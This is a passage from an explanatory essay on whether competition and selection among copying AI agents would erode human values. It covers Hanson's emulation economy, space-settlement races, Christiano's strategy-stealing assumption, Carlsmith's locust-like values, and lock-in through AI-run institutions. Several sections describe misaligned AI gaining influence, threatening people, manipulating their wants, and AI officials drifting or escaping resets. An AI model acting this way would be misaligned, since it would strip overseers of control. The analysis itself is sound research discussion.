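| 100 | $10 | $1,000 | $1 | $900 |
| 400 | $5 | $2,000 | $2 | $1,600 |
| 2,500 | $2 | $5,000 | $5 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 | $10 | $0 |

A human with a thousandth of the capital can live on the income from it alone once there are 2,500 workers. Before that, their wages and capital income together never fall below about $6.30 an hour. A human with no capital can't survive without help, although output is ten times what it was with 100 workers.

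Hanson advises people to spread their savings across shares and property, and suggests taxing copies of emulated minds to compensate those who lose out. His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes an economy in which employers train one emulation and copy it a million times, and emulations replace humans in most jobs. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argues that biological humans would have a great life in this economy, and that emulations would dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

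That comparison assumes that the emulations would respect property. Hanson thinks they usually would if they lived and worked among humans. He notes that short people don't band together to kill tall people, partly because they have tall friends and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next. But he also says that rebellions are more common among groups that society keeps apart, and he warns against treating emulations as slaves. Caplan's view also assumes that humans own capital when the change comes, but many people own almost none.

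### Would the copies' lives be worth living?

In the example, copies at the final wage can pay only for their hardware. If copies keep whatever they earn beyond that cost, their combined surplus peaks at 2,500 workers and disappears at 10,000. Copying continues past the peak because each new copy still covers its own costs, even though it lowers everyone else's wages.

Hanson still expects many of these lives to be worth living. An emulation that agrees to be copied prefers several poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Competition would also remove only the comforts that cost more than they add to earnings. If rest and friendship made workers more productive in the long run, lineages that allowed them would do better, so the $1 running cost would have to include some of both.

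Copies might also fear death less than we do. Hanson suggests that an emulation could regard the deletion of a recent copy much like forgetting a party after drinking too much. The copy's experiences since the copying would be lost, but other copies would still have all the earlier memories.

His argument is weakest where it relies on consent, because selection would favour workers who are willing to accept a hard life. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 emulations would refuse to work for $1 an hour and one would accept. Employers copy that one, and soon every worker says its life is worth living. Perhaps it enjoys the work, in which case copying it 10,000 times creates a great deal of happiness. But it may be unable to imagine refusing. We can't tell which from the workers' agreement, since employers would never have copied a worker who disagreed.

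Consent also means little if employers can shape it. Hanson notes that employers could test drugs or even torture on copies from the same starting point until they found one that would accept the job. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would do it if it worked. He also worries that pirates could steal a copy and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

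Assadi suggests that selection could give digital workers either more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Either might make them productive, but the difference would matter a great deal to the workers. Hanson gives no reason why joy should be the more efficient motive.

### A race across space

A population of AI agents that copy themselves could double every few days, far faster than anyone could settle new territory, so expansion may not relieve the pressure. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that the race for territory would also change the settlers. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it, that settlers differ in their aims or can change them, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

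In his model, a settlement gathers resources for a while and then launches small ships, or "seeds", towards other stars. The number of new settlements it founds is

G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a settlement launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, G is 1,000. Such a settlement could have launched fewer seeds earlier. Its descendants would then have moved ahead of everyone who waited, and they would still have increased in number. Selection at the front therefore favours ever earlier launches and faster ships, until each settlement founds only one new settlement on average (G = 1).

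A lineage that delays even slightly at each star falls behind. Suppose two lineages travel ten light years between stars at half the speed of light, so each journey takes 20 years. One launches its seeds after 100 years at each star, and the other stays ten years longer to enjoy the place. The faster lineage moves ten light years every 120 years, and the slower one every 130. After 12,000 years, the faster lineage is 1,000 light years from home and the slower one about 920. If they head in the same direction, the faster lineage reaches every new star first.

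Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would take whatever supported rapid growth and ignore slower projects, such as collecting most of a star's light. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up, because they would have inherited the same priorities. The settlers would put very little of what they used towards building a lasting civilisation.

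Hanson says that other assumptions are also reasonable, and that he has not fully considered slower waves of settlers with different aims. *Space races* notes another weak point, which is that his settlers make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. Crossing 100,000 light years in steps of ten light years takes 10,000 generations, while a ship that made the whole journey at once would need only one, and selection would have little chance to change its priorities. In a later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

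### Moloch and value erosion

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the best-known general version of this worry in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use filters, each earns $700. If one farmer stops, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. If everyone stops, they all earn nothing.

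Alexander calls this kind of trap Moloch, after a god who demanded child sacrifice. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they all value, some will do it, and the rest must follow or lose. Incentives alone can trap the fish farmers, but selection makes the trap harder to escape because farmers who keep paying for filters may go out of business.

Alexander thinks surplus wealth, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have kept the world from getting much worse. Copying AI agents would weaken several of these restraints at once. It could drive wages down to the cost of running an agent, and would remove the limits the human body places on work.

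Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition would permanently destroy most of the future's potential. By this standard, a future can be a catastrophe even if life in it is good. If the best achievable future were 1,000 times better than a pleasant one, ending up with the pleasant one would lose 99.9% of the possible value. Assadi thinks evolutionary futures could be catastrophic in this sense, because what is good and what is competitive overlap only partly. He leaves open how good or bad people's lives would be in such a future.

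### What might survive because it is useful

In his interview with Forethought, Carlsmith expects the winners of a long contest for the universe to be extremely intelligent, though perhaps not conscious, because they would need advanced technology and a deep understanding of nature. Real locusts and cancers grow quickly but are poor long-term competitors, since a locust can't build a spaceship and a cancer dies with its host.

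**Cooperation** has the best evidence in its favour, since it grew among most groups of Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor games. But cooperating agents may still exclude outsiders. Bostrom offers some hope that eudaemonic agents would be included. He argues that a war over resources would probably be fought between shifting alliances rather than between all the eudaemonic agents and all the rest. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in exchange for permanent protection, if advanced minds could make unbreakable promises.

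**Curiosity** should survive as long as discoveries give agents a competitive advantage. Hanson's model of space settlement assumes that technology has stopped improving, and an agent that kept looking for new ideas then might only be wasting time. Selection might also narrow curiosity long before that point. The agents that stopped showing their working in Pilgrim and colleagues' market were in a very simple environment, but their behavior suggests that a useful trait survives only in the forms that are rewarded. Agents could stay curious about cheaper manufacturing, for example, but lose their curiosity about history.

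**Moral motivation** could disappear if kindness slowed an agent's spread, even if very intelligent minds could discover what is right. Carlsmith compares this to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which false beliefs make people more powerful. Intelligent minds would usually find the truth, but strong enough selection for power would favour those that got that branch wrong, or that knew the truth and ignored it. But if competition ended early enough, the winners might still have some concern for others and be free to act on it.

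**Consciousness** probably matters most to how bad such a future would be, but there is very little evidence about whether it would survive. Since it evolved in animals, it may do something useful or come with other abilities that do, but that might be true only of brains like ours. Carlsmith argues that if a conscious person turned out to have a gold computer for a brain, a silver computer running the same program would be conscious too. This is a good reason to think an exact emulation of a conscious mind would be conscious, if such an emulation is possible. The argument is less helpful here because selection would keep changing the program. Experiments with evolving software can't settle the question either, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a program.

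## Can agents with good values hold their own in competition?

Hanson's settlers and Bostrom's fitness-maximisers win because they put everything into growth. But an agent that cares about art or friendship could do the same until the competition is over, then turn to what it cares about. If this works, competition changes how agents behave for a while but doesn't decide whose values shape the future.

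### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a post from 16 September 2019, is the standard statement of this idea. Christiano supposes that AI with aims nobody intended controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. He assumes that for every strategy the AI might use to gain influence, each group has one that works about as well. Each group should then end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99% of the total influence.

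The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If the AI gets rich by trading shares, a human group can have its own AI trade in the same way and pay the profits into a different account. Christiano adds that the humans need flexible influence, which they can put to any use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the very long run.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm in this game, and then use that strategy.

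A reader of Christiano's post objected that a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent will lose if the opponent's strategy is to shoot first. The reply was that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that a group should copy its rivals. The group could work out such a strategy for itself in advance. This answers the logical point, but a practical worry remains if a small group could destroy everyone else in a surprise attack. The larger side would need to know that it had an enemy, and its greater wealth would be no help once the attack had succeeded.

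### Spending now or later

Like Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, an agent that keeps spending part of its earnings falls behind one that reinvests everything. If two agents start equally rich and both earn 5% a year, compounded continuously, but one spends a tenth of its earnings while the other reinvests everything, the reinvesting agent will be e^(0.005t) times as rich as the other after t years. After 1,000 years, it will be about 148 times as rich.

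The second agent can avoid this by postponing its spending. The final gap depends on how long it spends before it starts to reinvest everything:

| Years of spending | How many times richer the first agent becomes | Second agent's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 48.8% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 37.8% |
| 500 | 12.2 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 148 | 0.7% |

Competition of this kind selects for patience, whether an agent ultimately wants paperclips or happy people. But a patient agent wouldn't have to wait forever. Growth of 5% a year for 1,000 years would multiply wealth by more than 10²¹, so agents would probably run out of new resources to claim much sooner. After that, an agent with secure property could spend what it had without falling further behind.

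However, patience is partly a matter of values. An agent that wants people alive today to live well can't put that off for 500 years. Christiano considers a case in which AI devotes all its resources to influencing the long-run future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs. With 1% of the resources, the AI would have about 9% of the influence (1 ÷ (1 + 9.9)). He regards this as a one-off advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied in the discussion of the post that even a one-off loss could waste much of the universe's potential value, if people would on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term.

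### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to give it the aims they want. If every such AI aimed to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paperclips.

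Human weakness explains several of the other exceptions. A paperclip-maximising AI could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make the same threat in return. It could also persuade people to want something different, which would redirect any AI that aimed to do what people want. People could protect themselves by moving into shelters and talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that life. Some values may also spread more easily than others. Christiano imagines a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, winning more converts than a subtler one.

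Threats could also give a minority more than its share. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy if it wants the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. Reckless agents could also profit from technologies that others avoid as too dangerous, but this concerns him less because he thinks people are more likely to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

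Agents with simple, explicit aims might form coalitions more easily than humans, who would need institutions to govern what they owned together. Those institutions could pursue aims of their own, such as short-term targets. Christiano also mentions that values change between generations, and that our actions may matter partly because they affect simulated civilisations. He worries much less about ordinary generational change than about AI, because he thinks we have good reason to let later generations decide for themselves, as earlier ones did for us.

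A majority doesn't have to copy everything a minority does, of course. It can often just stop the minority.

Dai's main objection was that safety and competitiveness conflict. A safe AI that respects its users' wishes will also defer to their mistakes, which a rival AI could exploit. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI with instructions to make money and keep the owner in control of it, and that this AI could judge far better than the owner how to do this. It wouldn't obediently start a car company because its owner had heard that they make money. Dai suspected Christiano of assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. The broader the instructions, the more the owner depends on the AI to interpret them correctly.

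### Labour, values and waste

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether good values would lose even if people could give AI any aims they liked. He distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. For example, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value.

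Like Hanson, Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive as workers in the long run. But human values could still compete if AIs did the work, fought the wars and brought back resources for people to use as they wished.

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch confuses. The first is an arms race, as among Alexander's fish farmers, in which everyone would gain from an agreed limit. He hopes better technology will make such agreements easier to enforce. The second is a rival that wants what everyone else regards as waste, and an agreement is no use against it.

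His main example is "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser would prefer not to burn most of a galaxy's matter as fuel, because it wants that matter for paperclips. A locust-like agent might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

For example, suppose two agents are racing for 100 galaxies, which they will share equally if they travel at the same speed. Either can go faster by burning a fixed proportion of everything it reaches. If only one does so, it gets to all 100 galaxies first and the other gets nothing. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources an agent has left to use:

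| Proportion burned | If neither agent burns | If only this agent burns | If both burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 5 |

If going faster burns 40% of the resources an agent gets, each agent does better by going faster, whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 instead of 50. Two paperclip maximisers would want a treaty to prevent this. If going faster burns 90%, neither has a reason to do it first, because it would end up with 10 instead of 50. But a locust-like agent would do it anyway, and its rival would then get 5 if it also burned 90% of its half, or nothing if it didn't.

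Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive way to run a society might involve exploitation or tyranny, and he thinks the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is too short a record to rule this out. An agent that checks whether its successors share its values spends resources on the checks. One that stops to ask whether its methods cause suffering loses time to a rival that doesn't, even if the rival would be appalled to learn that its own methods do.

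Carlsmith agreed with a questioner that bad values may have handicaps too. He also conceded that he had made his case easier by choosing the rival from among all possible values, since a rival that beats good agents is easy to imagine but might never exist. He still expects some pressure toward locust-like values, because an agent that starts to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it only as a means.

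Selection pressure against good values may be weaker than it sounds, because selection acts on what agents do. If a patient agent with good values does exactly what a locust-like agent would do for as long as the contest lasts, both spread equally fast and selection favours neither. The locust-like agent gains an advantage only by doing something the other refuses to do, such as burning what the other wants to keep. How often such sacrifices help an agent win therefore matters more than how ruthless the competition is overall.

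### The race for the frontier

If two civilisations expand through space, each keeping whatever it reaches in its own direction, and one is 1% faster, its territory at any moment extends 1% further. It therefore has 1.01³ times the volume of the other, or about 3% more. Few people would sacrifice much of what they value for that much extra space.

The faster side gains far more if it can cut the slower side off. Suppose the two start at the same time from homes ten light years apart, near the centre of a flat galaxy 100,000 light years across, and neither can ever take a star from whoever reached it first. The slower side's final share depends on where ships are allowed to go:

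| Rule | Slower side's share of the galaxy |
|---|---|
| Each side settles only its own half | 50% |
| Ships can go anywhere except through the other side's territory | about 23% |
| Ships can go anywhere | about 0.01% |

If both sides can travel freely, the slower side reaches a star first only if its journey is at least about 1% shorter than its rival's. All such stars lie within a circle about 500 light years in radius, and the faster side gets everything outside it. If the slower side can stop ships from crossing its territory, the faster side has to go around, and the slower side keeps a wedge of stars behind its home that extends to the edge of the galaxy.

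Delay has a similar effect. If both sides travel at half the speed of light and ships can go anywhere, a side that waits more than 20 years to set out gets no stars beyond its own. By then its rival could have reached the late side's home system, and from there it can get to every other star first. If each side instead kept to its own direction in open space, even a delay of 1,000 years would make little difference. When the rival was 50,000 light years from home, the late side would be 500 light years behind and have about 3% less volume.

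Christiano argues that our choices have little effect on how much of space we can eventually use, because they change the date of settlement by only decades, while the stars change over far longer periods. This is true for a single civilisation, or for several with guaranteed territories, but in an unrestricted race a few decades could decide who gets almost everything. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Carlsmith's talk, considers this a potentially serious failure of strategy stealing, since it would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect before launching probes.

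Rivals might also block one another within the Solar System. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a race to build a "Dyson swarm", a vast collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The panels would power the mining and manufacturing needed to make more panels. By the post's estimate, an actor that spent $500 million to start would have about 80 times as many panels four years later, so a rival would then need to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also build nearer the Sun and shade its rivals' panels.

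In the comments, one reader agreed that a year's lead could be decisive, but argued that for that reason nobody with the technology would let a rival get that far ahead. Another suspected that rapid growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone built much in space, which the post's author accepted was possible. If either reader is right, good agents would need to keep up from the beginning, since they might have no chance to recover later.

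### Attack and defence

All these calculations assume that nobody can seize territory from its first owner. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them with little effort. He concludes that letting locust-like agents compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.

Greenblatt's estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model. The main reason given for it in the discussion of the talk is that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. The first to arrive could devote a small part of its resources to defences, and an attacker would have to send far more to overcome them. A counterargument in the same discussion is that the most efficient structures might be huge and unable to dodge. Defenders would then have to give up these structures, and lose a lot of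 efficiency, to stay safe.

The 20% figure also assumes that locust-like agents destroy everything if attack is stronger than defence, and nothing if defence is stronger. But strong defences would also protect any territory these agents held. If they reached a tenth of the available territory first and kept it, the expected loss would be 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If they could also bypass slower civilisations, their share could be much larger. Greenblatt favours precautions until we know whether defence has the advantage.

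In 2026, Wiblin devoted a podcast episode to the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies, which supports the case for defence. If a civilisation in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, attacked ours with lasers, the beams would strike without warning. But the attacker would have to aim them using light that left our galaxy five million years before the beams arrived. The beams could hit stars, which follow predictable orbits, but would nearly always miss habitats that changed course at random.

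Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. However, light from their launch would arrive almost 280,000 years before they did, and defenders would only need to push them slightly off course. Invading ships would have to slow down, and the energy released would reveal their position. An attacker would usually use more resources than it could hope to gain, unless it caught a young civilisation unprepared.

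*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned website, disputes several steps in Millidge's analysis but says its conclusion is probably right. For example, it argues that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not work as a single weapon in combat, because the signals coordinating them can't travel faster than light. The whole discussion relies on known physics, and a civilisation millions of years older than ours might have weapons nobody has imagined.

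Even if war would be unprofitable, an agent might still start one. An agent that wanted to grow as fast as possible would avoid a war that left it smaller, but one that wanted to burn resources for the sake of it might not.

Greenblatt describes another danger that good defences would not remove. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and an advanced agent might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. He puts the chance that this is possible at around 40%, based on what well-informed people have told him. He doesn't count it as an attack because it would gain nobody any resources. But if it is possible, an agent with a tiny share of the universe could destroy the rest, and a majority could protect itself only by policing everyone.

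### Could selection favour altruists?

People who want wealth for their own enjoyment have a reason to spend it while they are alive, but those who want to help people in the distant future have a reason to keep it invested. Selection for patience might therefore favour altruists over selfish people, if it continued for long enough and later generations respected the savers' wishes.

It would favour other patient agents just as much. Suppose patient altruists and patient paperclip maximisers each start with 1% of all wealth, and everyone else spends a tenth of their earnings as before. After 1,000 years, the altruists and the paperclip maximisers would each have about 38%, and everyone else about 25%. The altruists would have gained on ordinary people but not on the paperclip maximisers. Altruists who spent their money on relieving suffering now would lose ground to both patient groups, as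 ordinary people would.

Altruists may also find it easier to work together than selfish agents do. Two agents that both want the greatest possible happiness for everyone have nothing to fight over, and either could hand its resources to the other without loss. But the same is true of two agents that both want as many paperclips as possible, and they might agree more easily on what counts as a paperclip than altruists would on what counts as happiness.

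Another member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, since companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could benefit from trading with each other forever without any conscious being gaining from it. Markets can help good values survive as long as the agents that hold them still have resources to spend.

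## Could lock-in stop selection, or selection undo lock-in?

If good values would lose a long competition, people might try to end the competition. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could do this, but that one is necessary only if the traits that help agents spread would crowd out what people value. He sees no strong reason to assume that they would or that they wouldn't. If consciousness and play make agents more productive, competition will preserve them without a singleton.

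### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two remedies in case the default course is bad. One is to prevent dangerous kinds of agent from arising. Checking each copy against the original would prevent almost all copying errors, but agents also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or share mental modules. Preventing every harmful result might mean banning experiments altogether. The dangerous traits are also already present, since some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with aims hostile to human values.

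The other remedy is to change which agents are fittest. A ban on outsourcing mental functions would often rule out the most efficient way to do a job. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it brought the greatest returns, and a government could use the revenue to subsidize minds that kept their wider interests.

In the earlier example, all-work agents grew richer by 5% a year, and an equally rich group that spent more on enjoyment grew richer by 4%. If the government transfers 10% of the all-work agents' earnings to the other group, which saves the money, both grow richer by 4.5% a year and neither displaces the other.

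This works only if the state has no rivals. A rival made up only of all-work agents would grow at 5%. If the two states started equally rich, the rival would be about 11 times as rich after 500 years and 118 times as rich after 1,000. Selection among states would then have replaced the selection among agents that the tax stopped. Bostrom adds that the state might foresee this and abandon its policy long before its rival overtook it. A singleton could keep growing at 4.5% indefinitely, because no other state could take advantage of its slower growth.

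### World government, treaties and defence

A state that is 118 times poorer than another is in danger only if the richer state can use its wealth to take what the poorer one has. Assadi therefore adds strong defences to the list of ways to avoid an evolutionary future, meaning a future determined by competition rather than by anyone's choice. His example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers did not need to compete with farmers until ships could reach them.

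Assadi's other two routes are a world government and strong coordination between independent powers. Bostrom would count an alliance as a singleton if it were permanent and could enforce its rules on everyone, so he and Assadi disagree less than it seems.

A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and he suggests a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. If the country's output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's, its share would reach only about 76%, though that might still be enough for conquest. If several countries accelerated together, none would gain such a lead.

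Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored the system themselves. Coordination is harder for states that might fight each other. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed land, but the second might refuse, because the first could use its gains to demand more later.

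AI might make such promises binding. In a Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. As a reason for caution, Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write code that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

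Assadi doesn't estimate the probability of an evolutionary future, but he gives a formula for its minimum. The formula multiplies the chance that no world government forms, the chance that coordination fails if there is no world government, and the chance that defence is too weak if both have failed. Someone who put each chance at 50% would get 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be about 80% confident that each of the three would succeed, even after the earlier ones had failed. These figures assume that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first.

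He concludes that it would be "a serious mistake to rule out" an evolutionary future. The formula supports this modest conclusion, but its result is a true minimum only if competition is certain to take over once all three routes fail. If Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds, competition might continue without changing whose values prevail.

A world government would also have to last. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have covered only a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth. If life has a billion years left, a million years is a thousandth of that.

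### A constitution run by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how an institution might last that long. They assume the institution has artificial general intelligence and starts with uncontested military and economic power. They claim only that such long survival is feasible, and accept that one could reasonably expect Darwinian competition to prevail instead.

Written rules leave gaps when an institution uses them to preserve its values. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created. An institution could instead store whole minds, either emulations of its founders or AI systems that had discussed many difficult cases with them.

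When a new question of interpretation arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also start several copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they reached the same verdict. Forethought's essay compares consulting the stored mind to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

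**Enforcement.** AI would do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the regime would not depend on human supporters who might turn against it. The AI systems would need stable aims, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because the AI need not exceed human ability and a dominant institution could ban more efficient but less reliable systems instead of competing with them.

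AI need not age or die, so it would also remove the problem of succession. But the paper cites an estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Longer lives would therefore do little to preserve a regime that could still fall to a coup or an invasion.

The stored minds must also survive faults in the hardware. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a record and compares them once a year, replacing any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent chance p of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

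3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 3 in 100 million. More copies reduce the risk very quickly:

| Copies | Chance that most are corrupt at one check | Chance of this happening in a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3 in 100 million | 3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 290 trillion | 1 in 290 million |

If the institution keeps the copies far apart, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all. Global disasters are rarer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. An institution with the same risk in every century would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run institution should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight,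 and AI could run on nuclear power.

### What extra copies can't fix

The figures in the table assume the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance at each check that a single software fault corrupts every copy. Over a million checks, the chance of losing the record is 63%, whether the institution keeps five copies or five thousand. The institution could reduce this risk by using different kinds of hardware and software, but it couldn't calculate the odds of a fault that nobody had thought of.

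Even a perfectly preserved record can lead to an outcome its writers never intended. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and judges decide that copied minds are citizens. If a faction with 1% of the population doubles its numbers every year while the number of other citizens stays the same, it has a majority after seven years. Nobody has altered the constitution, but the fastest-copying faction now wins elections. The judges could instead exclude copies, but then most minds might eventually have no vote.

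Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to detect such drift. For example, the institution could treat it as a warning if a judge that had learned a great deal about the modern world reached a verdict that its original version would reject after hearing a fair summary. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could keep its AI systems away from it. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy and technology altogether. These measures would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

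The paper also suggests asking many AI systems with slightly different experiences and following the majority. This works well against random errors. If nine judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But selection pushes many agents in the same direction. If officials who interpret their own powers broadly get more resources and more copies, a typical judge may come to favour broad powers. Once each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 73% of the time, so voting does worse than asking a single judge.

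### Selection among officials

If an institution often resets its AI officials to a tested state, as in Shulman's superorganisms, selection among them has almost no variation to act on, because each reset removes any habit that helped an official gain power.

Some jobs make this difficult. An investigator who has followed a case for ten years is little use after a reset, so the institution might exempt investigators. Suppose exempt officials can pass their memories and exemption to their copies, and managers copy them 1.2 times as often as other officials because of their experience. Their share of all officials would grow from 1% to half in about 25 rounds of copying. Selection would then favour freedom from resets, which allows other changes to accumulate.

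The institution could forbid exempt officials from copying themselves, or have officials that it resets more often supervise them. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a related safeguard he calls a safety pact, in which an agent about to be upgraded appoints an unaltered copy of itself to oversee the change and reverse it if the copy disapproves. This would help against sudden changes, but it might not stop slow drift if each new overseer had already drifted slightly.

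Competition might also continue among ordinary citizens and companies. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to do little more than control weapons of mass destruction and prevent the creation of rival powers and unauthorised departures into space. It could leave people free in most other ways because they would be unable to overthrow it.

But an institution that protected only its own power would not protect art or friendship. Citizens who gave up both to work harder could displace the rest while the constitution remained in force. Bostrom's singleton would therefore have to defend itself and also influence which citizens do well.

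Hanson has a different worry, which Assadi mentions in a footnote: a world government without competitors might decay with age, as organisms, companies, legal systems and software all seem to. Competition normally replaces a decaying company with a healthier one, but nothing outside a world government could replace it. Tests and resets might prevent individual AI systems from decaying, but they would help less if the rules had become so complicated that the government worked badly even when every official followed them correctly.

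### Outsiders and colonies

Halting change would be one of the surest ways for an institution to prevent internal drift, but it would leave the institution poorly prepared for outsiders. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign military threat unless one came from another planet.

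Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilisations the thing most likely to end an otherwise stable order, but they cite models in which first contact is billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about a million years on Earth, since a society could last that long even if it stopped changing entirely.

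All of this depends on technology that nobody has built. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century in history relied on the possibility of lock-in, but he admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". The later paper is much more detailed, but by its own account it still can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

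Colonies could turn into outsiders. A colony on the far side of the galaxy might wait more than 100,000 years for a court on Earth to answer a question about the rules, so colonies would have to interpret the rules themselves. Those that found reasons to expand faster could claim more territory.

Bostrom's solution is to give every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the singleton would require stricter checks on each new generation, so that the chance of defection approached zero. It would have to fall quickly, because the number of colonies would be growing. Suppose there are two colonies in the first generation, each with a 1% chance of defecting, and the number of new colonies doubles in each generation:

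- If the chance of defection halves each time, every generation adds the same expected number of defections, 0.02. After 50 generations, the expected total is one.
- If the chance falls to a quarter each time, the expected total never exceeds 0.04.

One defection would not necessarily undo the order, because loyal colonies might surround the defector or already hold all the territory within its reach. But a defector that began at the edge of settled space could expand into empty territory before the loyal colonies got there. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could wait to settle space widely until it had the technology to keep its colonies loyal.

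### When the winner locks in

Competition could itself produce a lasting order. If Bostrom's war of shifting alliances ended with one permanent alliance in control, that alliance would be a singleton, though war would have been a dangerous and wasteful way to reach it.

Forethought's essay describes a quicker way for one power to win. MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could become decisive. Suppose a country's capability doubles in six months, and each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. A second country follows the same path six months later:

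| Leader's doublings | Months since the leader started | How many times as capable as the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 27 | 26 |
| 15 | 29 | 365 |

If every doubling took six months, the leader would never be more than twice as capable. The acceleration can't continue forever, so the follower would eventually catch up if the leader didn't use its advantage. But the leader would have a strong reason to use it while it lasted.

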